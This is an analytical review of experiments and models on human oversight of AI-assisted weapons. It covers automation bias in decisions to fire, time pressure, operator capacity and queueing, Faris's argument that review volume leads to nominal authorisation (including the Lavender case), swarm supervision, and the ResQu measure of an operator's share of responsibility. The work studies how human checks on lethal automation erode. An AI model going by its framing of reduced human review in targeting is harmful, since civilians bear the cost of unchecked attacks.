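People accept bad advice even without time pressure. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could change their answer, and then chose whether to fire a missile.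 They had no time limit for these decisions.

| | 135 undergraduates | 423 US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Neither group was a military sample. The robot disagreed regardless of whether people were right, so when it disagreed with someone who was usually right, it was usually wrong. Its advice in those cases was worse than chance, yet most people followed it, even though it had warned them that it could make mistakes. They were somewhat less likely to defer when they had first identified the people on the ground as allies, which suggests some resistance to being persuaded to kill.

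Participants may have been reasonable to change their answers, given what they believed about the robot. Those in the online experiment rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Participants also had little chance to find out how accurate it was, because they got no feedback and completed only twelve trials. The robot agreed with them in six of those trials, and a 90% accurate robot would agree with a person who is right 72% of the time in about eight. Their mistake was to assume that an untested machine was skilled. A supervisor may make the same mistake with a newly fielded weapon, particularly if nobody reports what it hit.

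Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to leave people unsure. In the student experiment, participants who stuck to their answer against the robot had started with an average confidence of about 66 out of 100, compared with 49 among those who gave way. The robot's appearance mattered much less than initial confidence. Online participants reversed their identifications in 68% of disagreements with a humanoid robot and 65% of those with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box. People can therefore trust a weapon console too much even if it doesn't look human.

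### Knowledge of AI and military training

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 members of the public in nine countries to identify aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's. Participants gave a first answer, usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst that was randomly right or wrong, and could then change their answer. After AI advice, participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

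Those percentages include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they measure reliance on advice, and only part of that reliance was bias. Participants had good reason to want help, because in the practice rounds they averaged 53% correct on a question with two possible answers. People who had got every practice image right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, while those who had got none right switched more than 25% of the time. The experiment had time limits of 7 and 10 seconds, but Horowitz and Kahn combined the time limit and the amount of the aircraft hidden from view into a single measure of difficulty. Their finding that people switched more on difficult tasks therefore can't be attributed specifically to time pressure.

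Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with the 702 public survey respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier images, which participants could check against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in about 8% of cases and the civilians in about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The paper also gives simpler figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which seem to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

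Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups were much more prone to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, with rejection rates of about 45%. The trial counts cast doubt on this. Each cadet saw five easier images and received AI advice on about 44% of images, which gives about 519 trials with advice. The published rates cover 516, so they appear to include trials in which the AI merely confirmed the cadet's first answer. The study defined following advice as switching to match it, so a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice. The 45% figure probably reflects how often people were right the first time more than it reflects distrust of AI.

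The finding that cadets showed less automation bias is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues did not randomly assign anyone to training. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, and were much better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice compared with the civilians' 52%. On the other hand, the cadets switched nearly twice as often for a source that had undergone extensive testing as for one still being tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that training to reduce automation bias could be effective, but that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

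Training individuals may also not address the source of the problem. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures can instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows such an instruction may show no personal bias, and investigators would need to ask who wrote the procedure.

### Does time pressure always increase the bias?

Only experiments that vary the time limit while holding the task constant can show whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation, and their results conflict. Some support the usual warning that it does. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports one such result. In a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They detected fewer of the automation's errors when they had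 12 seconds than when they had 25.

But greater reliance can improve the result. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller (2009) with a highly reliable aid. When people had enough time, they tended to ignore the aid's recommendations and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure, they complied and did as well as the aid or better. The later paper's title indicates that such benefits are limited.

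A supervisor can also make more correct decisions overall while approving more wrong attacks. Suppose an aid recommends 100 attacks and 95 are right. An unhurried supervisor rejects ten of the right recommendations and four of the five wrong ones, making 89 correct decisions. A hurried supervisor rejects only two right ones and one wrong one, making 94 correct decisions but approving four wrong attacks instead of one. A commander interested in tempo and an investigator interested in civilian deaths could draw opposite conclusions from the same data.

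Rieger and Manzey (2020) found in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* that the effect of time pressure depends on when the advice arrives. In two laboratory experiments, participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage, alone or with an aid of high or low reliability.

| When the advice appeared | Effect of less time without an aid | Effect of less time with an aid |
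|---|---|---|
| Before the person's own inspection | Worse performance | Worse performance |
| After the person's own inspection | Worse performance | No such harm |

Perhaps people who have already inspected the image use the advice to fill gaps in what they saw, while people who see the advice first spend their few seconds looking for reasons to agree with it. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment. People with an aid also mostly did worse than the aid alone, though they could have matched it by always agreeing.

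That last result could support an argument for removing the human. The argument is strong if the aid's reliability in real use is known and both kinds of error are equally harmful. It is weaker for a weapon that encounters unfamiliar objects, because its accuracy on test images may not carry over and one mistaken attack may do far more harm than one needless refusal.

Time pressure had no clear effect on decisions in the most directly military test of it. For *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) recruited 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI's recommendation. They attacked in 96% of cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% where it was clearly wrong and 60% where it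 would kill enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure. The researchers report a significant effect on the attack rate only for the type of case, although they had expected time pressure to change decisions by making people rely more on the AI.

This is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem. The sample was small, and the statistics imply that the analysis of attacks covered only about 28 people. Salatino and colleagues do not report how often the AI was wrong or how often participants followed its wrong recommendations, so bias could have increased without changing the overall rate of attacks. Participants also read the scenario before they saw the recommendation, and Rieger and Manzey found that an aid presented in that order protected people from the effects of time pressure.

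Participants felt slightly less responsible when they had AI advice or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 75 without the AI to 69 with it, and from 73 with 15 seconds to 71 with 4 seconds. Both differences are statistically significant. Feeling less responsible does not make an officer less accountable, but it is a warning sign for a system that relies on the supervisor's sense of duty to keep them checking.

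Time pressure reduces what people can find out for themselves. Whether it also increases reliance on bad advice or harms the joint performance of person and machine depends on how good the machine is, whether people have examined the case themselves before seeing its answer, and whether they had any time to spare under the longer time limit.

Repetition may matter as much as the time allowed for each decision. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how people who oversee AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task by themselves, have to approve one request after another. These people can develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation also erodes the skills needed to check it. Their position paper is about software, and much of its evidence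 on agents comes from users' own reports. Still, the experiments on military tasks were too short to show what happens to a supervisor after months of approving mostly correct recommendations. Rebensky's missions lasted five minutes each, and the cadets' survey took about twelve minutes in all.

### Explanations and the time they take

If people accept wrong advice because they can't see how the machine reached it, an explanation might help. Human-factors researchers call a display "transparent" if it shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, about half of them with military tasks. When people were responding to a machine's proposals or supervising it, they tended to understand the situation better and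 perform better with transparent displays, without a heavier mental workload.

Two earlier reviews, which van de Merwe and colleagues summarise, found that more transparency did not consistently improve performance, and one experiment found signs of greater mental effort in people's pupils. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, the best designs make people engage critically with the advice and check it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. A well-worded explanation for a wrong label may reassure an operator who would otherwise have looked again.

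An explanation also takes time to read, even when supervisors rate the workload as low. In the drift-diffusion illustration, a supervisor with a ten-second window had eight seconds to weigh the evidence and was right 92% of the time. If three of those seconds go to reading an explanation that contains no new evidence, accuracy falls to 87%. The explanation therefore has to improve accuracy by more than five percentage points to be worth showing. A note that the object is flying at 60 metres per second, far too slowly for a rocket, might easily do that, but a paragraph about the classifier's confidence probably would not.

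Another approach is to make people think before they can rely on the machine. Holbrook and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance on an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. For decisions about killing, Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. A planner with ten minutes could write down a first judgement before looking at the recommendation, and an investigator could later see what changed afterwards. If an operator has only ten seconds, forming a first judgement would take up part of that time, and in missile defence it may leave no time to consider the recommendation.

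## How many engagements one person can supervise

A decision window that is long enough for one target may be too short for five. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to review a target, and five missiles appear at once, each with a decision window of 60 seconds. The operator can review only three before time runs out. Under approval control, the other two get through. Under veto control, the weapon engages them without any human check, so it could hit something that had been misidentified as a missile. If nothing else appears that hour, the operator is busy for less than 2% of it, and someone looking only at the hourly average would think there was plenty of time.

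### Utilisation and waiting

Utilisation is the share of a supervisor's time that decisions take up:

**Utilisation = arrival rate × review time**

Suppose a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each target that software nominates. At four nominations a minute, utilisation is 4 × 20/60, or 1.33. The reviewer can finish only three a minute, so the backlog grows by one every minute, and after an hour a new nomination has to wait 20 minutes. To keep up, the reviewer has to cut the average review to less than 15 seconds. An order to clear the queue therefore requires faster reviews, even if it doesn't specify a review time.

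At two nominations a minute, utilisation is 0.67 and the reviewer is idle for a third of the time. Nominations still have to wait, because they arrive unevenly. The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue, in which one reviewer takes nominations in order, arrivals are random and independent, and review times vary randomly around their average. The average wait before a review begins is

wait = t × ρ/(1 − ρ)

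where t is the average review time and ρ is utilisation. At two a minute this comes to 40 seconds, twice as long as the review itself.

| Nominations per minute | Utilisation | Average wait before a 20-second review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 10 s |
| 2 | 0.67 | 40 s |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 100 s |
| 2.9 | 0.97 | Nearly 10 minutes |
| 4 | 1.33 | Grows without limit |

A target's decision window keeps running while the target waits for review. In the same model, the chance that a nomination is still undecided T seconds after it arrives is e^(−(1 − ρ)T/t). With a 60-second window, two nominations a minute and reviews averaging 20 seconds, the supervisor would miss the deadline for 37% of targets despite being free a third of the time. Discarding expired targets would shorten the queue and make fewer decisions late. If every review took exactly 20 seconds, the average wait would fall to 20 seconds.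 Salvos would lengthen the wait, but the model doesn't account for them because it assumes that targets arrive independently.

Performance seems to drop well before people are busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. A supervisor who takes 20 seconds to review each nomination reaches 70% at 2.1 nominations a minute.

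### Shorter reviews, fewer reviews or fewer arrivals

Engineers study how an overloaded operator should divide their time with decision-queue models, in which accuracy rises with the time spent on a task but every waiting task loses value. Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, modelled an operator who watches camera feeds and decides whether some feature is present. In their example, the chance of a correct decision after t seconds is

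f(t) = 1/(1 + e^(5 − t))

This curve is S-shaped, staying low for the first few seconds, rising steeply at around five and then levelling off. The operator has 30 seconds for ten feeds, an average of three seconds each.

| Feeds examined | Time for each | Chance of a correct decision on each | Expected correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 s | 12% | 1.19 |
| 5 | 6 s | 73% | 3.66 |
| 4 | 7.5 s | 92% | 3.70 |
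| 3 | 10 s | 99% | 2.98 |

The best policy is to ignore six feeds and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four, though this depends on how accuracy rises with time. If each extra second adds less accuracy than the one before, as it did for the supervisor with no leaning in the drift-diffusion illustration, the operator should give every task equal time. But the supervisor who expected 95% of objects to be hostile had an S-shaped curve for recognising harmless ones. That supervisor would recognise about 20% of harmless objects with three seconds for each and 51% with six, so dividing the time among all the objects would make a harmless helicopter easier to miss.

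In a second version, each waiting feed loses value at a fixed rate, so the operator should hurry when many are waiting and slow down as the queue shrinks. With ten feeds, each losing 0.02 per second, the operator should skip the first four under the paper's formula, spend 6.8 seconds on the fifth, and work up gradually to 8.9 seconds on the last. When feeds keep arriving, the operator achieves the most if there is only ever one in the queue. At a loss of 0.01 per second, this means about one new feed every nine seconds.

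These models reward correct decisions but do not penalise wrong ones, which is a serious omission for weapons. They also treat a skipped task as only a lost opportunity. That is roughly true under approval control, but under veto control, if the supervisor skips six targets out of ten, the weapon attacks all six.

Limiting arrivals avoids this problem because every target that reaches the supervisor gets a review. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, considered an operator whose speed depends on how hard they have been working. They proved that a simple rule for when to release the next task keeps the backlog under control at the highest arrival rate any rule could handle. A planner can use such a rule to delay reviews of nominated buildings, but it doesn't suit air defence because the officer has no control over when rockets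 arrive.

Gupta and Srivastava (2022), in *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues*, also modelled fatigue. Their operator can rest, skip a task, review it normally or review it carefully, and works fastest when neither bored nor overstressed. Careful review brings a higher reward but takes longer and tires the operator, which slows later reviews, so the best choice depends on the length of the queue and the operator's state. Gupta and Srivastava say a designer should ideally control task arrivals so that skipping is never the best option. They chose the numbers in their illustration themselves, and assumed that a computer could read the operator's state from brain activity or eye movements and that the operator would follow its advice.

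### Experiments on operator capacity

Most capacity experiments count vehicles per person, which is a different measure from decisions per minute. The usual link between the two is a formula for "fan-out", the number of vehicles one person can handle:

fan-out = neglect time/interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can operate without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it. If a drone can fly unattended for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one person can supervise six such drones, a number called the fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell objected that this calculation leaves out the time vehicles spend waiting for the person, and they added it to the interaction time. In this example, an average wait of 30 seconds would reduce the fan-out from six to three.

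Twelve people, mostly officers or officer trainees, took part in the test. Each supervised four simulated armed drones attacking air defences, at one of several levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. In the busier scenario, including waiting time in the calculation lowered predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. Even with veto control, the reduction was 36%. These percentages are rough because only three people were tested at each level.

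Drones waited mostly because people did not notice that they needed attention. This accounted for 63% of waiting time in the quieter scenario and 72% in the busier one, far more than the time drones waited while the person dealt with another drone. The M/M/1 queue assumes that the reviewer always knows when something is waiting, so its 40-second wait may be too low. One decision aid seems to have made the problem worse. It highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, and people became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

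In Cummings and Guerlain's missile-retargeting study, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to new targets. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared every four minutes or every two. Perhaps each decision became harder because there were more missiles to compare. If so, review time rises with the number of weapons, and a utilisation figure based on a fixed review time will be too low for a large force.

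Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared this result with other simulator studies:

| What the person had to do | Most vehicles handled |
|---|---|
| Navigate and manage the mission with little help | 1 |
| Approve the computer's proposals, with some help with navigation | 4–5 |
| Set high-level goals for munitions that search and coordinate by themselves | 8 |
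| Assign targets to missiles that navigate by themselves | 12 |

Under a rough classification, the people in charge of 12 missiles still approved the computer's suggested assignments. They could handle more missiles because navigation was automatic, so a force may be able to give one person more weapons without giving up human approval of targets.

The number of vehicles an operator can handle is a poor measure of oversight, however, because an operator can appear to be handling more drones while checking their proposals less. Most of these studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. In Dunlap's experiments with four to eight armed drones, operators got used to accepting the drones' proposals, which were usually correct, and attacked more things that weren't targets at the higher levels of automation.

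How many drones one person can supervise also depends heavily on the task. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, one experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 drones when only monitoring their technical condition. Participants in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, who also had to analyse sensor data and plan flights, found three drones manageable and more than six harder. Neither figure measures how many targets a person could judge.

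*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiment, which tested the effect of changes in the number of drones. Thirty-four people recruited online watched a series of seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to report its colour. When the number of drones changed by two or four from one clip to the next, accuracy hardly differed from when the number stayed the same. Compared with that baseline, participants were less accurate after a rise of eight or more and more accurate after a large fall.

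After small reductions in the number of drones, people also felt more burdened than if they had supervised the lower number all along. A supervisor's performance may therefore depend on the previous minute as well as the current load, and average utilisation doesn't capture this. The evidence is thin, because Hunt and colleagues split the 34 people between two studies and compared averages without reporting significance tests. They did not identify a number of drones at which performance collapsed, and nobody in the task had to judge a target. They also note that software could do most such monitoring, leaving the person to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

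### Faris's argument about volume and time

Faris (2026), in *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, argues that human control depends on how many targets software nominates compared with the time people need to examine each one. More computing power and data let software nominate more targets, but the number of trained reviewers and the hours they can work limit how many can be examined. Once nominations exceed that limit, a force can leave some unused, spend less time on each, pass reviews down the hierarchy, or turn them into checklists. In all but the first case, a person still approves every attack but may not have judged it. Faris calls this "nominal authorisation".

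On this view, a weapon's degree of autonomy is a poor guide to where human control will fail. Software that only nominates targets can still overwhelm the people who review them. An Israeli rifle sight holds back a soldier's shot until it is likely to hit. Faris thinks this strengthens human control, because the sight can prevent a shot but can't start one. In missile defence, where reviewing each engagement may be impossible, Faris accepts that people exercise control in advance by choosing where to put the weapon and when it may fire.

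In the paper's abstract, Faris presents the ratio as the limit on meaningful human control, but in the detailed argument he or she writes only that it "could be" a key limit. Faris adds there that the evidence doesn't establish a universal threshold or show that the ratio matters more than command pressure, rules of engagement, staffing or opaque software.

The evidence supports the weak form of the claim. Reviewers can't keep up when utilisation is above 1, because cases then arrive faster than they can be reviewed, but it takes evidence to show that volume made real reviews so short. Faris's main case is Lavender, Israeli software that reportedly scored people in Gaza as suspected militants and nominated up to 37,000 of them, with reviewers spending about 20 seconds on each. At that pace, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, or roughly a week for five people working eight hours a day. Ten-minute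 reviews would take about 6,200 hours, which 50 people could finish in 16 days. Volume alone therefore did not force anyone to review a target in 20 seconds. Commanders also chose how many reviewers to use, how quickly they wanted results and how much checking they considered necessary.

Faris gives neither the number of reviewers nor the rate at which nominations arrived, so readers can't calculate the ratio even for this case. Faris also worked from secondary sources and made all the assessments alone. The paper usefully identifies a quantity that militaries should measure, but it does not show how control changes as that quantity rises.

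Research on patent examiners provides better evidence for part of the argument. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which states the same constraint as volume × review time ≤ capacity, cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This supports Faris's view that less time leads to more lenient approval. But patent examiners have hours for each application, and these examiners had less time because their employer cut it, not because applications surged. A direct test would vary the rate of nominations with a fixed number of reviewers and count how many planted errors they caught.

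### More supervisors, groups of targets and whole missions

A force that expects four nominations a minute can reorganise the work in several ways. The figures below assume the same random arrivals as before and 20 seconds for each full review.

| Arrangement | Utilisation | Review of each target |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 1.33 | Less than 15 s |
| Two supervisors sharing one queue | 0.67 each | 20 s, after an average wait of 16 s |
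| Two supervisors who both check every target | 1.33 each | Less than 15 s from each |
| One supervisor approving groups of four | 0.33 | 5 s on average |
| One approval for a whole swarm mission | Close to 0 | None |

Adding a supervisor preserves individual review only if the two divide the targets between them. Having both check every target may catch more errors, but it doesn't increase the number they can handle. They should share one queue, because with separate queues the average wait would be 40 seconds, and one supervisor might sit idle while the other had a backlog. Two supervisors could have reviewed all five missiles in the opening example. A second supervisor requires extra staff and some coordination, since each may assume that the other is dealing with a target. Investigators would need a record of who reviewed what.

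Approving several targets together can reduce a supervisor's review work if the targets are related. If four objects came from the same launch site on similar paths, the supervisor may learn something about all four from one careful check of the site. If the software grouped unrelated targets only because they appeared together, each target needs its own check. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A group of four then has a 19% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a group of ten has a 40% chance. A supervisor who suspects one target must either refuse the whole group or split it up, which brings back the work that grouping was meant to save. Waiting for a group of four to form also takes 45 seconds on average from the first arrival, so grouping by time of arrival is of little use in missile defence.

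In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants who could organise drones into teams managed the teams instead of directing each drone. Grouping drones, as opposed to targets, can give a supervisor more time to judge targets, unless commanders assign that supervisor more drones.

A supervisor who approves a whole swarm mission sets the area, the time limit and the kinds of target, and the swarm then chooses what to attack. The supervisor judges the plan as a whole. If the swarm will make 50 attacks and 5% of its choices are wrong, the supervisor can expect two or three wrong attacks but can't know which ones. In a town, the supervisor would be approving attacks on people and objects that nobody had looked at.

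The supervisor could keep a veto over each attack during the mission, but every proposed attack would then have to wait in a queue again. If 24 drones each found a target at the same moment and each review took 20 seconds, one person would need eight minutes to review them all. Redirecting the swarm may also be slow. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) studied people who guided a simulated swarm in a search task over a delayed link. They found evidence that an operator may need to let a swarm settle after one command before giving the next. An order to stop might not need such a pause, but a supervisor who wants to steer the swarm away from one building and continue the mission might have to wait.

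## Measuring a supervisor's share in the outcome

An operator who approves 200 targets a day has the same duty towards each target as one who approves five, but probably has less influence over which ones the weapon attacks. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a way to measure this influence in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They define a person's causal responsibility as the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains when an observer knows all of the machine's measurements, conclusions and recommendations.

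### Entropy and the human share

Entropy measures how hard an outcome is to predict. If an outcome Z can take several values, each with its own probability p, its entropy in bits is

H(Z) = −Σ p log₂ p

If a weapon attacks half of the objects it meets, its attacks are as unpredictable as a coin toss and have an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.14 bits if the weapon attacks 98% of them, and to zero if it attacks all of them. The conditional entropy H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows Y.

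Douer and Meyer's measure is the ratio of the two:

**Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)**

Here Z is the action carried out, Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them and Yₛ is the action it selects. The score is 0 if someone who knew all the machine's variables could predict every attack, and 1 if knowing them would not help at all.

Suppose software recommends an attack for half of the objects it detects. The person approves 80% of those recommendations and orders no other attacks. The weapon then attacks 40% of all objects, and the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is 0.97 bits. When the software recommends no attack, the outcome is certain. When it recommends one, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, which averages 0.36 bits over all objects. The person's share is 0.36/0.97, or about 0.37. If the person approves 98% of the recommendations instead, the share falls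 to about 0.07.

### The weapon example

In Douer and Meyer's example, a weapon detects every object in an area, and its software labels each one as a target or as "noise", meaning something it should not attack. The operator knows how reliable the software is and has separate information about the object. For example, the operator may know what the object looks like, while the software relies on its electromagnetic signature. The operator weighs both the label and the separate information before making the final decision, and can attack something the software called noise. In this case, the formula reduces to H(Z | Y)/H(Z), where Y is the software's label.

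The result depends mainly on how well the software and the operator can each tell targets from other objects. Douer and Meyer express this as a sensitivity, d′, the number of standard deviations between the average readings for targets and for other objects. With a neutral threshold, a d′ of 1 means being right about 69% of the time, and a d′ of 2.3 about 87%.

If the software's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share falls below 20%, and if it is three times the operator's, the share is close to zero. If the software's sensitivity is less than a third of the operator's, the operator is almost fully responsible. When the two are equally good, the operator's share is 40% to 60%, but when they are equally poor it is 60% to 80%, because the software's advice is then of little use.

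The operator's share also grows when the designers and the operator disagree about how serious different errors are. When the software is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is under 10% if both use similar thresholds for calling something a target. It rises to 40–50% if the thresholds differ more than tenfold, because a rational operator then gives less weight to advice that reflects someone else's priorities.

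Approval control and veto control get the same score in this model. Either way the operator has the final word, and the only difference is whether they must press a button to allow an attack or to stop it. Douer and Meyer infer that the two do not always differ as much as people think, but they reach this result by leaving time out of the model. They also conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because an operator can hold an important role and still contribute almost nothing.

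### Why a high score need not mean good supervision

The measure does not indicate whether an attack was right. Suppose the software in the earlier illustration assesses 200 objects and recommends attacking 100 of them, and 20 of those recommendations are wrong.

| What the supervisor refuses | Score | Right attacks | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| The 20 wrong recommendations | 0.37 | 80 | 0 |
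| 20 recommendations at random | 0.37 | 64 on average | 16 on average |
| 20 right recommendations | 0.37 | 60 | 20 |

The score measures only how far a person departs from the machine's advice, so a supervisor who catches every error gets the same score as one who decides by tossing a weighted coin or one who protects only the enemy.

Under the full formula, informed vetoes can score lower than random ones. For example, an operator might refuse to fire at any "rocket" that the radar shows flying slower than 100 metres per second. The machine has that speed reading too, so its variables predict every refusal and the operator scores 0, even if the refusals save every helicopter. The random supervisor still scores 0.37, because nothing in the machine's data predicts a random veto.

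The score also depends on which cases investigators include. If a console shows the operator only objects that the software recommends attacking, and investigators calculate the score from those cases alone, the recommendation never varies and so cannot explain any variation in the operator's decisions. An operator who refused one recommendation in a thousand would then get a score of 1. To avoid this, investigators would need records of the objects that the software did not recommend attacking.

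### Adding time to the model

Douer and Meyer leave the effect of decision time to future work. Their model could be extended to include it by letting the operator's sensitivity depend on the length of the decision window, but nobody has tested this extension on weapon operators.

In the earlier drift-diffusion illustration, a supervisor who leaned toward neither answer was right 69% of the time after one second of weighing evidence and 84% after four. Those figures correspond to d′ = √T, where T is the time in seconds. Suppose also that the software has a d′ of 2.3, that 40% of objects are targets, and that missing a target is one and a half times as bad as a false attack.

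| Time to weigh evidence | Supervisor's accuracy alone | Supervisor's calculated share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 69% | 12% |
| 4 s | 84% | 42% |
| 9 s | 93% | 52% |
| 16 s | 98% | 54% |

Cutting the time from sixteen seconds to nine hardly changes the supervisor's share, but cutting it from four to one removes most of it. The share never gets much above one half, because even a perfect supervisor would agree with this software whenever it was right, which is 87% of the time. A regulator who required a share of, say, 80% would therefore exclude good software as well as bad supervision.

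Missed deadlines also affect the supervisor's measured share differently under veto control and approval control. Suppose a supervisor would approve 80% of recommendations but runs out of time on half of them, at random. Under veto control, the attacks that time out go ahead, so the weapon carries out 90% of its recommendations and the supervisor's share falls from 0.37 to 0.24. Under approval control, the same delays stop the attacks, so only 40% go ahead and the share rises to 0.67, because the formula counts each missed deadline as a human refusal. Anyone applying the formula to a real weapon would first have to separate missed deadlines from refusals in the log.

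### Calculated, observed and felt responsibility

The calculated share assumes a rational operator, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether real people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students played factory quality inspectors. They saw rectangles of varying height and had to reject those that probably came from a group of taller, "defective" items. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified each item. Each student made 100 decisions with a good aid and 100 with a poor one, and the researchers analysed the last 50 of each. Half the students did an easy version of the task and half a hard one.

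Douer and Meyer put each student's actual choices into the formula to get an observed share.

| Person's own ability | Aid's ability | Calculated share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (d′ = 1) | Poor (d′ = 1) | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good (d′ = 2.3) | 12% | 46% |
| Good (d′ = 2.3) | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

Three of the four predictions were fairly close. The exception was the group with poor ability and a good aid, whose members kept overruling the aid. Their sensitivity with the aid was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the aid alone, so they would have done better by following it. Their larger share in the outcome came partly from the extra mistakes they made by overruling it.

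In a second experiment, 30 students with poor ability used a good aid in two settings. One matched the students' priorities. The other almost never missed a defective item but also flagged 65% of the good ones, so about half of its warnings were false. The students' observed share was 43% with the first setting and 85% with the second, compared with predicted shares of 12% and 73%. Similarly, tuning a weapon's software to flag anything that might conceivably be a rocket would leave more of the decision to operators, but would also give them more false alarms to sort through.

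The students then rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, those with poor ability gave themselves 2.5 with the good aid and 4.3 with the poor one. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, average felt responsibility had a correlation of 0.94 with the observed share. But the students seem to have based their ratings more on how good they thought the aid was than on what they had contributed. An operator who has heard that a new weapon is excellent might therefore feel little responsibility for its attacks, even before using it much.

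These experiments offer encouraging evidence for the model, but their conditions were very different from those of air defence. Each rectangle stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, nobody was in danger, and the students learned after every decision whether they had been right. Weapon operators rarely get such feedback, and without it they may misjudge both the machine's abilities and their own.

### Low influence and legal liability

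A low score is an average over many decisions, but a court has to judge a single decision. In the helicopter case, the operator could have approved 98% of recommendations over the previous year and still have been able to prevent this particular attack by refusing it. Douer and Meyer compare their measure with an earlier one that captures this ability to change a particular outcome. It gives each person a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice determined the outcome. The C-RAM operator's refusal would have stopped the gun without any other change, so N is 0 and the responsibility is 1. If two officers had approved the shot and either approval was enough, N would be 1 for each of them and the responsibility one half.

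Neither number measures what the operator ought to have done. Someone who approves every recommendation without looking at the screen scores 0, but neglecting the job should not be a defence. An operator who approved everything because there was no time to do anything else has the same score and a much better defence. Distinguishing the two requires evidence about the time available and what was on the screen.

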